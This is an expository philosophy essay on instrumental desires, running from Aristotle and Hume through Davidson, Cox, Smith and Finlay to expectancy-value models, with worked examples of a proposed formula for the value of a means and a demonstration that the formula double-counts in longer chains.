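# Wanting one thing because of another: the instrumental structure of human desires and the limits of correlation

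## Wanting something for itself and wanting it for something else

An instrumental desire is a desire for one thing as a means to another. Miriam, for example, wants a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccination would make it less likely. If she did not mind having flu, or thought the vaccine useless, she would have no evident reason to want it. The example comes from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), a paper about how machines could learn what people value. But the subject belongs mainly to ethics, the philosophy of mind and the psychology of attitudes, and philosophers have discussed it since Plato.

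Researchers can also describe what people want without mentioning means or ends, by asking many people what they favour and recording which answers tend to occur together. For example, people who dread flu may tend to be keener on vaccination. Such a description can predict a good deal, but it is an open question how much it leaves out about someone like Miriam.

### Desires and attitudes

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. The term covers mild wants, such as hoping a parcel will come today, as well as cravings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup. If she cannot, she will feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant, notice her mind returning to it, and think tea seems like a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. The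 most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories focus on pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention, or a form of learning from reward.

The action-based theory already includes a belief about means. Nora goes to the kettle because she believes that doing so will get her tea. That belief connects a desire with an action, whereas in Miriam's case a similar belief connects one desire with another. She can have both desires while sitting at home with every clinic closed.

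Most theories treat the object of a desire as a state of affairs rather than a thing. Nora wants it to be the case that she drinks some tea soon, and a cup that she owned but never drank would not satisfy her. This phrasing is a little unnatural, but it is useful here because beliefs about means also concern states of affairs. Miriam, for example, believes that her having the vaccination would make it less likely that she has flu. A desire also does not have to be in a person's mind at every moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes occurrent desires, which are playing some part in a person's mental life at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. Miriam can go for weeks without thinking about flu and still want not to have it.

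An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable stance towards an object, an action or a policy. Desires are attitudes, and so are approval of a smoking ban and dislike of a politician. Terms vary between fields. De Font-Reaulx uses the word "values" because AI safety researchers do, and invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference".

### Ends, means and instances

When a person wants one thing as a means to another, the second thing is the end of that desire. Avoiding flu is the end of Miriam's desire for the vaccination. She may want to avoid flu for the sake of something else, perhaps because it is miserable or because she loses wages when she is ill. An ultimate end is something a person wants for no further end.

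A means-end belief is a belief that one thing would bring about another or make it more likely. "Means" has a broadly causal sense here, as when drinking coffee is a means to staying alert, an example from Dealy's *On Giving Yourself a Sign* (2024). The belief need not be certain. Miriam can have one while knowing that some vaccinated people catch flu. Nor does it need to be true. Dealy retells a well-known case in which Bernie wants a gin and tonic and believes that his glass contains one, when it contains petrol. His false belief makes sense of his wanting a sip just as well as a true one would.

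An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. An instrumental desire is one explained by a desire for an end and a belief that the thing desired is a means to that end. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, recommends a definition of this kind because it is neutral between two views. Some philosophers hold that Miriam's desire for the vaccination simply consists of her desire to avoid flu and her belief about the vaccine, while others regard it as a further state of mind. Both sides can accept that the desire to avoid flu and the belief explain it. Cox adds that the explanation is rational, meaning that the desire and the belief make sense of what she wants. A blow to the head might also cause somebody to want a vaccination, but it would not make sense of the desire.

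The definition of intrinsic desire includes the words "at least partly" because a desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well. He wants this for the child's sake, but also because he knows he would have trouble sleeping if the child were doing badly, and he does not want to lose sleep. Philosophers often use "instrumental" as shorthand for "merely instrumental", which makes it sound as though a desire has to be one or the other. Mixed desires like the father's are probably common. Many people want their work to go well both for its own sake and for the salary, and would struggle to say how much each reason contributes.

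A realizer desire is a desire for something because it would be an instance of what one wants, rather than a cause of it. In the encyclopedia's example, a drunken reveller is keeping someone awake, and the person in bed feels like yelling at him but wants to hold back. If the reason is that the reveller might respond by throwing rocks at the window, holding back is a means, and the desire to hold back is instrumental. But the person may also want, for its own sake, to be civil and tolerant. Holding back is itself civil behaviour, so the same restraint can be a means to one end and an instance of another. Miriam could be in this position too, if she wanted to be considerate towards a frail colleague and regarded having the vaccination as a way to do so.

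Realizer desires, like instrumental ones, are explained by a further desire and a belief, but the belief is of a different kind. The belief that restraint is a form of civility is about what civility is, so no experiment on the effects of restraint would bear on it. Evidence about the vaccine's effects, however, bears directly on whether Miriam has reason to want it.

### Early accounts of means and ends

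The best-known early statement of the idea is that of Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which begins by ordering human pursuits according to what they are for. Bridle-making falls under the art of riding, since riders need bridles, and riding in war falls under strategy, whose end is victory. In each case people pursue the subordinate end for the sake of the higher one. Aristotle then argues that the ordering cannot go on for ever. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and vain", so there must be something that they desire for its own sake. (Whether he and later writers are right that every chain must end is a separate question from whether there are chains.)

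A few chapters later, Aristotle allows for mixed cases like the father's. He says people choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of something else, and never choose happiness for the sake of anything else. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue both for themselves and because they think these will make them happy. To support the claim that people choose these four for themselves, he says we would still choose each of them if nothing resulted from it. This remains a natural way to test whether a desire is at least partly intrinsic.

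Aristotle's opening example arranges crafts in an order, but each craftsman's desires need not follow that order. A bridle-maker may care nothing for victory and want only to sell bridles. Explaining what someone wants requires looking at that person's own ends and beliefs.

Plato had come closer to this in an earlier dialogue, the *Lysis*. Socrates says that a sick person values medicine for the sake of health, and health for the sake of something else, and that the series must lead back to some first thing for whose sake people value all the rest. He also describes a father whose son has drunk hemlock. If the father believed that wine would save the boy, he would highly value the wine and the cup that held it, but only for his son's sake. The example has the same parts as Miriam's case: an end, a belief about what would serve it, and a new desire for something the father might otherwise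 have ignored.

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume considers avoiding pain an ultimate end. The man might also say he wants health because he needs it for his occupation, which he wants for the money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". A single desire can therefore serve several ends at once.

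Hume used the chain as one of his arguments that reason alone cannot be the source of morality. Reason can show which actions lead to which results, but a person also has to care about the results. If an end were totally indifferent to us, he wrote, we should feel the same indifference towards the means. This implies that the desire for a means ought to disappear when the desire for its only end does.

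These writers agree more about the structure of desires than about how to classify particular ones. The man in Hume's example wants health only because sickness hurts or because he has to work. Plato's *Republic*, in a translation from the University of Cambridge, lists health with thinking and seeing among the things people value both for themselves and for their consequences. It puts exercise, which Hume also used as an example, in a different class. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Why Be Good?*, Plato's brother Glaucon says that people choose physical training and medical treatment only for their results. One can accept that desires form chains without accepting any particular list of ultimate ends.

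### Correlations between attitudes

Two attitudes are correlated across a group of people when those who have one are more likely, or less likely, than the others to have the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey asks 100 people whether they strongly want to avoid flu and whether they want a vaccination. Of the 50 who strongly want to avoid flu, 40 want the vaccination. Of the other 50, only 15 do. A common measure of correlation for yes-or-no answers runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. Here it comes to

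(40 × 35 − 10 × 15) / √(50 × 50 × 55 × 45) ≈ 0.50,

which is a fairly strong positive correlation. Anyone who knows a person's answer to one question can make a better guess at the other.

A correlational account describes how attitudes vary together, but not which attitudes explain which. It can include many attitudes at once, as well as facts such as age and income. De Font-Reaulx thinks such accounts are insufficient, but he gives a good example of their success. Spotify can predict that he will enjoy a band he has never heard by using data on how other people's listening correlates with his own. The prediction requires no theory of why anyone likes the band, and there may not be much of a theory to give for a taste in music.

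A correlation between attitudes across a group is different from a person's belief that two things go together. The survey result describes 100 people, none of whom needs to be aware of it, while Miriam's belief is her own and concerns vaccines and influenza, not other people's opinions. Either can exist without the other. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, high earners are more likely than other people to prefer opera to country music, but an opera-lover need not have any belief about income and opera. And if all 100 people in the survey wanted equally strongly to avoid flu, that attitude would not vary and so could not correlate with anything, but every one of them might still want the vaccination because they wanted to avoid flu.

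A means-end belief is also more than a belief that two things go together. Suppose Miriam has read that vaccinated people catch flu less often, but thinks this is only because they are more careful in general. She believes that vaccination and avoiding flu go together, but not that getting vaccinated would help her avoid flu. Her wish to avoid flu therefore gives her no instrumental desire to get vaccinated.

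Beliefs of this weaker kind can still support a desire. In one of Dealy's examples, Tom has messaged Judy to ask whether she likes him, and he badly wants to receive a text that reads "Yes". He wants the text because it would be a sign that she likes him, not because he thinks it would cause her to. Dealy, following the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, calls this a signatory desire. Tom's desire, like Miriam's, depends on another desire and a belief, but he wants evidence of what he hopes for, while she wants something that would help bring about what she hopes for.

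### Two claims

The first claim is that people hold many of their attitudes because of their attitudes to further ends. De Font-Reaulx holds a strong version, in which a complicated hierarchy of expected-value calculations connects the things people want, and he cites cognitive neuroscience in support. Almost anyone can say what vaccination and exercise are for, so they fit the claim better than supporting a football team does. These examples show that attitudes can have this structure, but finding out how many do requires empirical research. Hume's assumption that people can report their own reasons also needs checking.

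The second claim is that such an explanation contains information that correlations do not. The correlation of 0.50 is symmetric, so it does not show which attitude explains the other. If Miriam stopped minding flu, she would lose her reason to want the vaccination. But if she stopped wanting the vaccination because she learned that it did not work, she would still want to avoid flu. The survey, taken once, does not establish either result. De Font-Reaulx makes a parallel point about utility functions, which represent a person's ranking of outcomes with numbers. A utility function can represent how much Miriam wants the vaccination and how much she wants to avoid flu, but not that she wants the first because of the second.

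A defender of correlational accounts could reply that more data would help, such as surveys that also cover beliefs and follow the same people over time. The direction also does not matter for many purposes. A clinic can decide how many doses to order from the correlation alone. But to predict how Miriam will react to news that this year's vaccine works badly, the clinic would need to know why she wanted it.

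## What it is for one desire to depend on another

Miriam could want to avoid flu, believe that a vaccination would help, and yet want the vaccination only for some other reason. Perhaps her employer is offering vaccinated staff a small bonus, and that is all she has in mind. Her wish to avoid flu gives her a reason to want the vaccination, but it is not why she wants it. So to say that Miriam wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu is to say more than that she has both desires and the belief, and philosophers disagree about what more is being said.

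### Having a reason and acting for it

The best-known statement of this point is about actions rather than desires, and comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson holds that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that his action is of that kind. For example, a man who flips a switch may want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do so. But a person can have such an attitude and belief and still perform the action for some other reason. They explain his action only if he acted because of them.

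When Davidson wrote, many philosophers denied that reasons could be causes. Influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, they thought that a person's reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. Davidson borrowed an example from one of them, A. I. Melden, in which a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn. He knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. The action fits the pattern of signalling, but he might have raised his arm to wave to a friend. Davidson concluded that the "because" in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal" is causal, and challenged anyone who disagreed to identify another kind of explanation. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, an account of the debate, he was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again. The view still has critics, including Hieronymi (2011), whose *Reasons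 for Action* offers a different account of how a person's own reasons explain an action.

We can test whether the bonus is Miriam's reason for wanting the vaccination, without talking about causes, by asking whether she would lose interest if there were no bonus. This kind of test is often good, but it can go wrong when a second reason would replace the first. Suppose she wants the vaccination only to avoid flu and has given no thought to the bonus. If she stopped minding flu, she might remember the money and want the vaccination for that. She would then still want the vaccination, even though avoiding flu had been her only reason until that point. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson discusses a similar problem about free action, which he credits to Harry Frankfurt. A man may act from his own wants and beliefs even though something else would have made him do the same thing without them.

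### Causes of the wrong kind

Davidson also found a serious problem for his own view. He imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement that they gave him a reason to make, but he does not loosen his grip for that reason, or even on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

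A chain can also go wrong outside the body. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at somebody, misses by a mile, and startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested handling such cases by requiring events to follow roughly the course the killer had in mind. Davidson was unsure whether this would work for the pigs. He thought the climber's case was harder, because there the chain goes wrong between the man's thoughts and his hand. He despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the person's reasons for it.

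Theories of desire face similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Dennis Stampe to the action-based theory, which treats desires as dispositions to act. A tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault. Nerves may dispose him to serve that way, but he does not want to double fault.

Davidson adds that the problem remains even if the climber's desire and belief must first make him want to loosen his grip. We would still have to explain how they produced this new want and how it loosened his grip. An account of instrumental desires has to explain how an end and a belief produce a new want, and they can also do this in the wrong way. Suppose Miriam lies awake worrying about flu and thinking about the vaccine, but is too tired to connect the two. She gives up on sleep, turns on the television, and sees a drama about a nurse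 so charming that she wants a vaccination in the hope of meeting someone like him. Her wish to avoid flu and her belief about the vaccine helped cause this desire, but she does not want the vaccination in order to avoid flu.

The neutral definition Cox recommends excludes this case because the end and the belief do not make sense of the new desire. They explain it only because they keep Miriam awake. The requirement that they make sense of it seems correct, but it identifies what the deviant cases lack without analysing it.

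### A separate desire, or the same two states

Suppose Miriam wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu, in the ordinary way. It is still unclear whether her desire for the vaccination is an additional state of mind. On the causal account, her desire to avoid flu and her means-end belief together produce a third state, the desire for the vaccination. On the constitutive account, she has only the first two states, and wanting the vaccination consists of having both, suitably related, just as owning a pair of shoes consists of owning a left shoe and a matching right one.

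Michael Smith defends the constitutive account in his half of *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004). In a passage Cox quotes, Smith says instrumental desires are "nothing over and above" the non-instrumental desires and means-end beliefs that explain them. He also thinks that being rational about means consists in coherence between those desires and beliefs, rather than in a condition on choices or intentions.

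If Smith is right, the "because" in "Miriam wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu" is still informative, but it does not relate a cause to a separate effect. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* gives an example of this kind of explanation. We learn something about a killing when we learn that it was a suicide, although the suicide did not cause the killing.

### The argument from necessitation

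The constitutive account is widely accepted. Cox argues that the usual argument for it, which he calls the argument from necessitation, fails. His example is Jane, who wants to exercise because she wants to keep her health and believes that exercise is a means to it. The argument has two premises:

- Necessarily, if Jane wants to keep her health, believes that exercise is a means to this, and is fully rational, then she wants to exercise.
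- The best explanation of this necessary connection is that her wanting to exercise consists of those three things.

"Necessarily" here means that there is no possible situation, however strange, in which Jane meets the three conditions but lacks the desire to exercise. If that desire were a separate state, it would be hard to see why she could not meet the conditions without having it.

Cox replies that "fully rational" is ambiguous. It could mean that Jane conforms to every principle of rationality, and one such principle is plausibly that people should want what they believe to be the means to their ends. The first premise is then true, but the second is false. Given her end and her belief, Jane's conformity consists partly of her desire to exercise, so that desire cannot consist even partly of her conformity. Cox compares this with paying tax. If the law requires people to pay by the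 end of the year, anyone who has fully obeyed it by then must have paid. But paying is part of what obeying the law consists of, not the reverse.

Alternatively, "fully rational" could mean that Jane has a disposition to conform and that nothing gets in its way. Her rationality would then be like the dryness of the powder in a bomb, a comparison Cox finds in Sydney Shoemaker's work. A flame sets off dry powder because of the laws of nature, and with different laws it might not. In the same way, Jane's disposition would lead her from her end and belief to a desire to exercise, but not in every possible situation, so the first premise is false on this meaning.

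Adding to the argument that Jane's disposition actually operates would restore the necessary connection, but the problem with the tax example would return, because part of what it is for the disposition to operate is for Jane to come to want exercise. Cox suspects that Smith's "suitable relation" has the same problem. If an end and a belief are suitably related when they trigger a rational disposition, the desire for the means need not follow. If they are suitably related only when the disposition has produced that desire, the relation already includes the desire it was meant to explain. Amy Kind had earlier made the same basic objection in a debate about people's beliefs about their own minds, and Cox says it has had much less influence on philosophers who write about desire.

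The objection does not refute the constitutive account, but it removes the account's most popular support. It also makes the dispute look more like a question about how minds happen to work than one that definitions could settle.

### How instrumental desires come and go

Cox's preferred argument begins with how instrumental desires change. When a rational person acquires an end and a belief about a means to it, she comes to want the means. When she wants something merely as a means and then loses either the end or the belief, she stops wanting it. Cox calls these changes the cognitive dynamics of instrumental desire. Either account is compatible with these changes, and cognitive science is far from being able to observe directly which states are present. Cox therefore asks which account explains the changes better.

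His weakest consideration is efficiency. Suppose Miriam believes that each of five precautions would help her avoid flu, and wants to take all five. On the causal account she has 11 states: the desire to avoid flu, five beliefs and five further desires, each of which has to be linked to its causes. On the constitutive account she has only six, the desire to avoid flu and the five beliefs. The saving would be large, since most people have many instrumental desires, but nobody knows whether minds are built as economically as possible.

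Cox gives more weight to redundancy. Miriam's desire to avoid flu, together with her belief and her rationality, is already enough to incline her to book an appointment. A separate desire for the vaccination would incline her to do the same, so it would add nothing. A defender of the causal account could say that a stored desire saves effort, because Miriam does not have to think about flu every time she passes the clinic. However, a standing end and a standing belief might guide her just as well without her thinking about them.

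Cox relies most on how deeply instrumental desires depend on their sources. Smith had pointed out that an instrumental desire disappears immediately when the person stops desiring the end or stops believing that the means serves it. He argued that if the desire for the end had merely caused the desire for the means in the past, there would be no reason for the desire for the means to disappear, just as a footprint remains after the foot has gone.

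Cox thinks that Smith dismisses the causal account too quickly. A footprint outlasts the foot that made it, so it is a poor comparison if the causes have to keep working. A light, for example, stays on only while its switch is on, even though the light and the switch are different things. An end and a belief might sustain a desire for the means in the same way, and the desire would then disappear if either of them did.

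This reply shows that the causal account is consistent with the facts. Cox still favours the constitutive account because the dependence follows from it automatically, just as someone who loses one shoe no longer has a pair. The causal account must also assume that the end and the belief go on sustaining the desire, and connections of that sort sometimes fail. Cox argues that if these connections failed, there would be stray instrumental desires, which persisted after the person had lost the end or the belief that produced them. He says nobody has observed any.

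That claim needs more support than he gives it, since people do seem to keep wanting some things, such as money, after they no longer have the ends for which they first wanted them. It is also unclear what would count as a stray. An instrumental desire is one that an end and a belief explain. Suppose that Miriam stopped minding flu but still wanted her yearly vaccination. A defender of the constitutive account could say that her old desire had disappeared and a new, intrinsic one had replaced it. That may be right in some cases, but if a defender can say it in every case, the absence of stray instrumental desires is not evidence for the constitutive account.

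### Why an end should move anyone to the means

Cox takes it for granted that rational people come to want the means to their ends. Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard ask what makes this happen. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which Finlay quotes, Nagel considers a thirsty person who puts a coin in a vending machine. Thirst alone might move someone to drink, but to put a coin in the slot the person must also know about money and vending machines. Nagel says that adding this knowledge to the explanation still does not show how it combines with thirst to produce the action.

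Finlay lists three simple explanations. Human psychology might be such that an end and a belief about the means together move people to act. They might instead produce a separate desire for the means, as on the causal account. Or people might have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want, which natural selection could have favoured. (The standing desire seems to postpone the problem. It would have to combine with the belief that inserting a coin is a means, and Nagel could ask again how a desire and a belief combine.)

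Nagel, Korsgaard and other rationalists think such explanations are incomplete because they depend on how human minds happen to work, which could have been different. Korsgaard imagines a being who can work out the means to her ends but is not moved by that knowledge. We can also imagine a thirsty man whose belief that a machine contains drinks moves him to walk away from it. If his behaviour and ours both just result from how minds happen to work, it is unclear why only ours is reasonable. Rationalists conclude that people can recognise that they have a reason to take the means to their ends, and that this recognition can move them without help from a desire.

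If this argument is right, followers of Hume are wrong that all motivation comes from desires. And if even buying a drink requires motivation that comes from reason, then perhaps reason can also move people to act morally when they have no desire to.

Finlay, who sides with Hume, finds inadequate the obvious reply that a person's reasons simply are desires and beliefs of the kind Davidson described, because "reason" has more than one meaning. Metal fatigue may be the reason a plane crashed, but it is not a reason in favour of crashing. Likewise, a desire and a belief may be the reason someone bought a drink, but that does not explain how a person can be moved by what she sees as a reason in favour of buying one.

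What moves people is a separate question from what reason requires of them. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, says that most philosophers think practical reason obviously requires us to take the means to our ends, but have been silent about the basis of this requirement. She also argues that the requirement cannot stand alone, because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are principles that direct us to adopt certain ends. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to something one merely happens to desire. Even if all these claims are true, Miriam might still want the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, and we can explain her desire without showing that she ought to have it.

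### Finlay's answer

Finlay argues that the rationalists' own view of desire removes the problem. Nagel asks only how a desire to drink can move someone to insert a coin, not how it can move someone to drink, so he seems to accept that wanting something essentially involves some motivation towards it. Finlay then asks what someone with this motivation could be motivated to do.

The motivation involved in a desire cannot always be motivation to do what one wants, because many of the things people want are not actions. A father may want his children to be happy. Their being happy is not an action of his, and he would be just as satisfied if they made themselves happy. His desire can, however, move him towards making it so that they are happy. In the same way, wanting to drink involves motivation towards making it so that one drinks. To believe that inserting a coin is a means to drinking is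 to believe that inserting it is part of making it so that one drinks. Motivation towards an end is therefore already motivation towards whatever one believes to be the means, so if Finlay is right, there is no further link between the two for reason to supply.

He thinks that the link looks mysterious only because of how Nagel describes the action. If you ask someone at a vending machine what she is doing, she will probably say that she is getting a drink. She is also pushing small metal discs through a slot, but she doesn't think of it that way. The need for a belief doesn't make the coin a special case either, because even someone who wants to swallow a drink has to believe that there is liquid in her mouth.

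On Finlay's view, a desire for a drink can move someone to insert a coin without any separate desire to insert it. This is close to the constitutive account, since it explains the action using only a desire for the end and a belief about the means. But Finlay disagrees with Smith about the role of reason, and groups him with Nagel and Korsgaard on this issue, because Smith holds that practical reason, not the desire for the end, generates the desire for the means.

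### People who fail to take the means

Finlay distinguishes between having some motivation towards an end and having enough to act. So even if wanting an end involves being moved towards the means, a person can want the end and neglect the means. In one of his examples, a man wants a soda but would have to spend commemorative quarters that he prizes, so he keeps the coins and goes without. His desire can still move him to look out for another way to get a drink.

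Finlay's example of Jason is harder. Jason wants a relationship with his brother's wife, Libby, but he is decent and never acts on it, even by flirting. Nobody else knows. Finlay looks for the motivation in Jason's thoughts. When Jason considers a job abroad, he may briefly count the distance from Libby against it before recoiling from the thought. He may also avoid doing things that would make her think less of him. Finlay calls these mental steps towards the end, or towards protecting it. He thinks actively wanting something always involves some such step, which may be as slight as an automatic search for means.

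Davidson describes a person who wants something and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, but never connects the two. He considers this no stranger than failing to draw a conclusion that follows from one's beliefs. Finlay could say that this person, too, already has some motivation to look for means, and that this motivation will extend to the action once she sees it as a means.

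Desires for the impossible are a harder case for his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of wanting never to have been born and wanting pi to be a rational number. Finlay says people may look for means even when they know there are none, since some process of thought has to bring that knowledge to mind. This is possible, but he gives no independent evidence that it always happens.

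Korsgaard's unmoved reasoner is the most important test. Suppose a colleague of Miriam's says that she wants to avoid flu, and a nurse is giving free vaccinations at the next desk. The colleague believes that the vaccine works, does not mind needles and has nothing else to do, yet she feels no inclination to have one, even in thought. A rationalist can say that she wants to avoid flu and is being irrational. Finlay has to say that she does not actively want to avoid it, though she may have a disposition to want this at other times. That is reasonable, and many people would doubt that she meant what she said.

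Finlay's explanation depends on a theory of desire, and he accepts that it fails if motivation is not essential to desiring. On a pleasure-based theory, the colleague wants to avoid flu if she is disposed to feel pleased when she seems to be avoiding it and displeased when she does not. The encyclopedia reports Galen Strawson's argument that there could be creatures with such feelings but no dispositions to act, possibly including people with certain neurological injuries, and that they would still seem to have desires. Finlay rejects pleasure-based theories partly because they make it seem an accident that desires move people. His argument is strong against opponents who share his view of desire, but it gives others much less reason to agree.

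### Where the accounts make different predictions

The causal and constitutive accounts make mostly the same predictions about Miriam. Both predict that she would stop wanting the vaccination if she no longer wanted to avoid flu or no longer believed that vaccination would help, provided that she was rational and had no other reason to want it. Finlay would say that her desire to avoid flu no longer moved her towards vaccination, but the practical result would be much the same.

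The accounts disagree about whether a desire for a means could outlast the end or the belief. On the causal account it could, through an ordinary malfunction, like a light that stays on because of a faulty switch. On the constitutive account this is impossible, even for an irrational person, although a new desire for the same thing could appear. The causal account also allows that the desire might take time to fade, whereas on the constitutive account it should end immediately. A measured delay would be hard to interpret, however, because people often take time to absorb bad news. Miriam's desire might seem to linger because she still half believed in the vaccine.

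The causal and constitutive accounts also differ on what could happen if someone changed the desire for the means directly. Suppose a hypnotist tries to remove Miriam's desire for the vaccination without changing her wish to avoid flu, her belief about the vaccine or the relation between them. On the causal account he could succeed, just as one can unscrew a light bulb without touching the switch. On the constitutive account he could not, because there would be nothing separate for him to remove. Nobody can yet change a desire so precisely. Researchers can more easily change people's ends or their beliefs about means, but the two accounts predict the same result for most such changes.

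## How the value of a means is computed from ends and beliefs

Neither the causal nor the constitutive account determines how strongly Miriam should want the vaccination. Presumably she should want it more if she dreads flu more or thinks the vaccine works better. Psychologists expressed this idea mathematically in the 1950s, and de Font-Reaulx has since proposed his own formula. It gives sensible answers in simple cases like Miriam's but wrong ones in longer chains, though the mistake is easy to fix.

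### Expectancy-value models

An expectancy-value model predicts a person's attitude to something from what she expects it to lead to and how good or bad she thinks those results would be. Milton Rosenberg tested an early version in 1956. He asked American students how much satisfaction they would get from each item on a long list of goals, and how far a particular policy would help or hinder each one. One of the policies was to let members of the Communist Party speak in public. Rosenberg multiplied the two ratings for each goal and added up the products. Students with higher totals tended to be more favourable to the policy. (To find out whether their beliefs had produced their attitudes, a researcher would have to change the beliefs.)

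Martin Fishbein gave the model its best-known form in the 1960s:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

A is the person's attitude to an object. Each b is the strength of her belief that the object has a certain attribute or consequence, and each e is her evaluation of that attribute or consequence. Because the beliefs can be about any attribute, the model covers more than an object's value as a means. For example, someone might favour a vaccine partly because a local firm makes it.

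The totals depend on how researchers number their scales. Suppose Miriam and a colleague rate, from 1 to 7, how likely the vaccination is to protect them from flu and to give them a sore arm. They also rate how good or bad each result would be, from −3 to +3. Miriam rates protection 6 for likelihood and +3 for goodness, and the sore arm 6 and −1, so her total is (6 × 3) + (6 × −1) = 12. Her colleague rates protection 7 and +2, and the sore arm 3 and −2, for a total of 8. Miriam should therefore favour the vaccination more than her colleague does. But researchers could just as well number the seven points on the likelihood scale from −3 to +3. The same answers would then give Miriam a total of 4 and her colleague 8, so the colleague should favour it more. Probabilities avoid this problem because their zero is fixed.

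Even with probabilities, the wording of a consequence can make a large difference to the score. Suppose Miriam thinks her risk of catching flu this winter is 0.05 with the vaccination and 0.20 without it. If a questionnaire lists "getting flu" and she gives it −100, the vaccination scores 0.05 × −100 = −5. If it lists "staying free of flu" and she gives that +100, the vaccination scores 0.95 × 100 = 95. Neither figure measures what she would gain from the vaccination, because she has a good chance of staying well without it and some chance of catching flu with it. Rosenberg's question about helping and hindering is better in this respect, since answering it requires a comparison.

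### De Font-Reaulx's formula

The formula that de Font-Reaulx proposes makes the comparison explicit. It gives the value of an outcome o, by which he means how the person would judge o if she encountered it, including outcomes she has never thought about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, or how much she wants it for its own sake. The outcomes x₁ to xₙ are those that o would affect, according to her beliefs. Impact(o, x) is the difference between what she can expect with respect to x if o occurs and what she can expect if it does not:

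Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not-x)P(not-x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not-o) + V(not-x)P(not-x | not-o)]

P(x | o) is the probability she gives to x on the assumption that o occurs. Since x either occurs or does not, the probabilities of x and not-x add up to 1, and the expression simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not-x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not-o)].

The first bracket is how much x matters to her, and the second is how much difference o makes to its probability.

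De Font-Reaulx does not put numbers into his example of Miriam, but it is easy to do so. Let flu be worth −100 to her and no flu be worth 0, with the risks of 0.05 and 0.20 that she gave above. If she has no wish for the vaccination for its own sake, its value is

(−100 − 0) × (0.05 − 0.20) = 15.

The answer is the same if no flu is worth +100 and flu is worth 0, so the wording no longer matters. The units are arbitrary, and only comparisons between the numbers are meaningful. If Miriam also minds needles enough to give r(o) a value of −4, the vaccination is worth 11 to her. If r(o) is below −15, she would rather risk the flu.

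If flu mattered half as much to Miriam, at −50, the vaccination would be worth 7.5. If she did not mind flu at all, it would be worth nothing, as Hume's remark about indifference implies. The value also depends on her beliefs. If she has recently had flu and believes this gave her as much immunity as the vaccine would, she puts her risk at 0.05 with or without the vaccination, so it is again worth nothing.

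De Font-Reaulx uses immunity to distinguish his formula from value iteration, a reinforcement learning method for calculating the total value of a situation. Miriam's risk after vaccination is 0.05 in both cases, so a measure of her total prospects would put the vaccinated state at −5 whether or not she was already immune. His formula subtracts the prospects she would have had without the vaccination, which makes it better suited to measuring how much reason she has to want it.

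### Adding a third link

The formula should also work for a means to a means. Suppose a clinic may open near Miriam's office, and its only effect on her would be to raise her chance of getting vaccinated from 0.3 to 0.7. De Font-Reaulx does not work through such a chain, so the check that follows is not his.

We can first find the right answer without his formula. If the clinic opens, Miriam's risk of flu is (0.7 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.20) = 0.095. If it does not, her risk is (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.7 × 0.20) = 0.155. The clinic therefore reduces her risk by 0.06, and since flu is worth −100, the clinic is worth 6. We can get this result more quickly because, in a chain like this, the effect of the first link on the last is the product of the effects along the way, as Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) show in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a review of research on beliefs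 about causes. The clinic raises the chance of vaccination by 0.4 and vaccination changes the risk of flu by −0.15, so the clinic changes the risk of flu by 0.4 × −0.15 = −0.06.

To apply de Font-Reaulx's formula to the clinic, we need the value of having the vaccination, which is 15, and the value of not having it. Not having it is also an outcome, so the same rule should apply. Not having it raises her risk of flu from 0.05 to 0.20, so its value is −100 × (0.20 − 0.05) = −15. The difference between the two values is 15 − (−15) = 30, so the clinic is worth 30 × 0.4 = 12, twice the correct value of 6.

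The formula counts the same difference twice. Miriam is better off by 15 with the vaccination than without it, and −15 is that same difference measured from the other side, so subtracting one from the other doubles it. The error grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a grant would raise the chance that the clinic opens by 0.5. The grant should be worth 3 to Miriam, but the same rule values the clinic at 12 and its absence at −12, which makes the grant worth 24 × 0.5 = 12.

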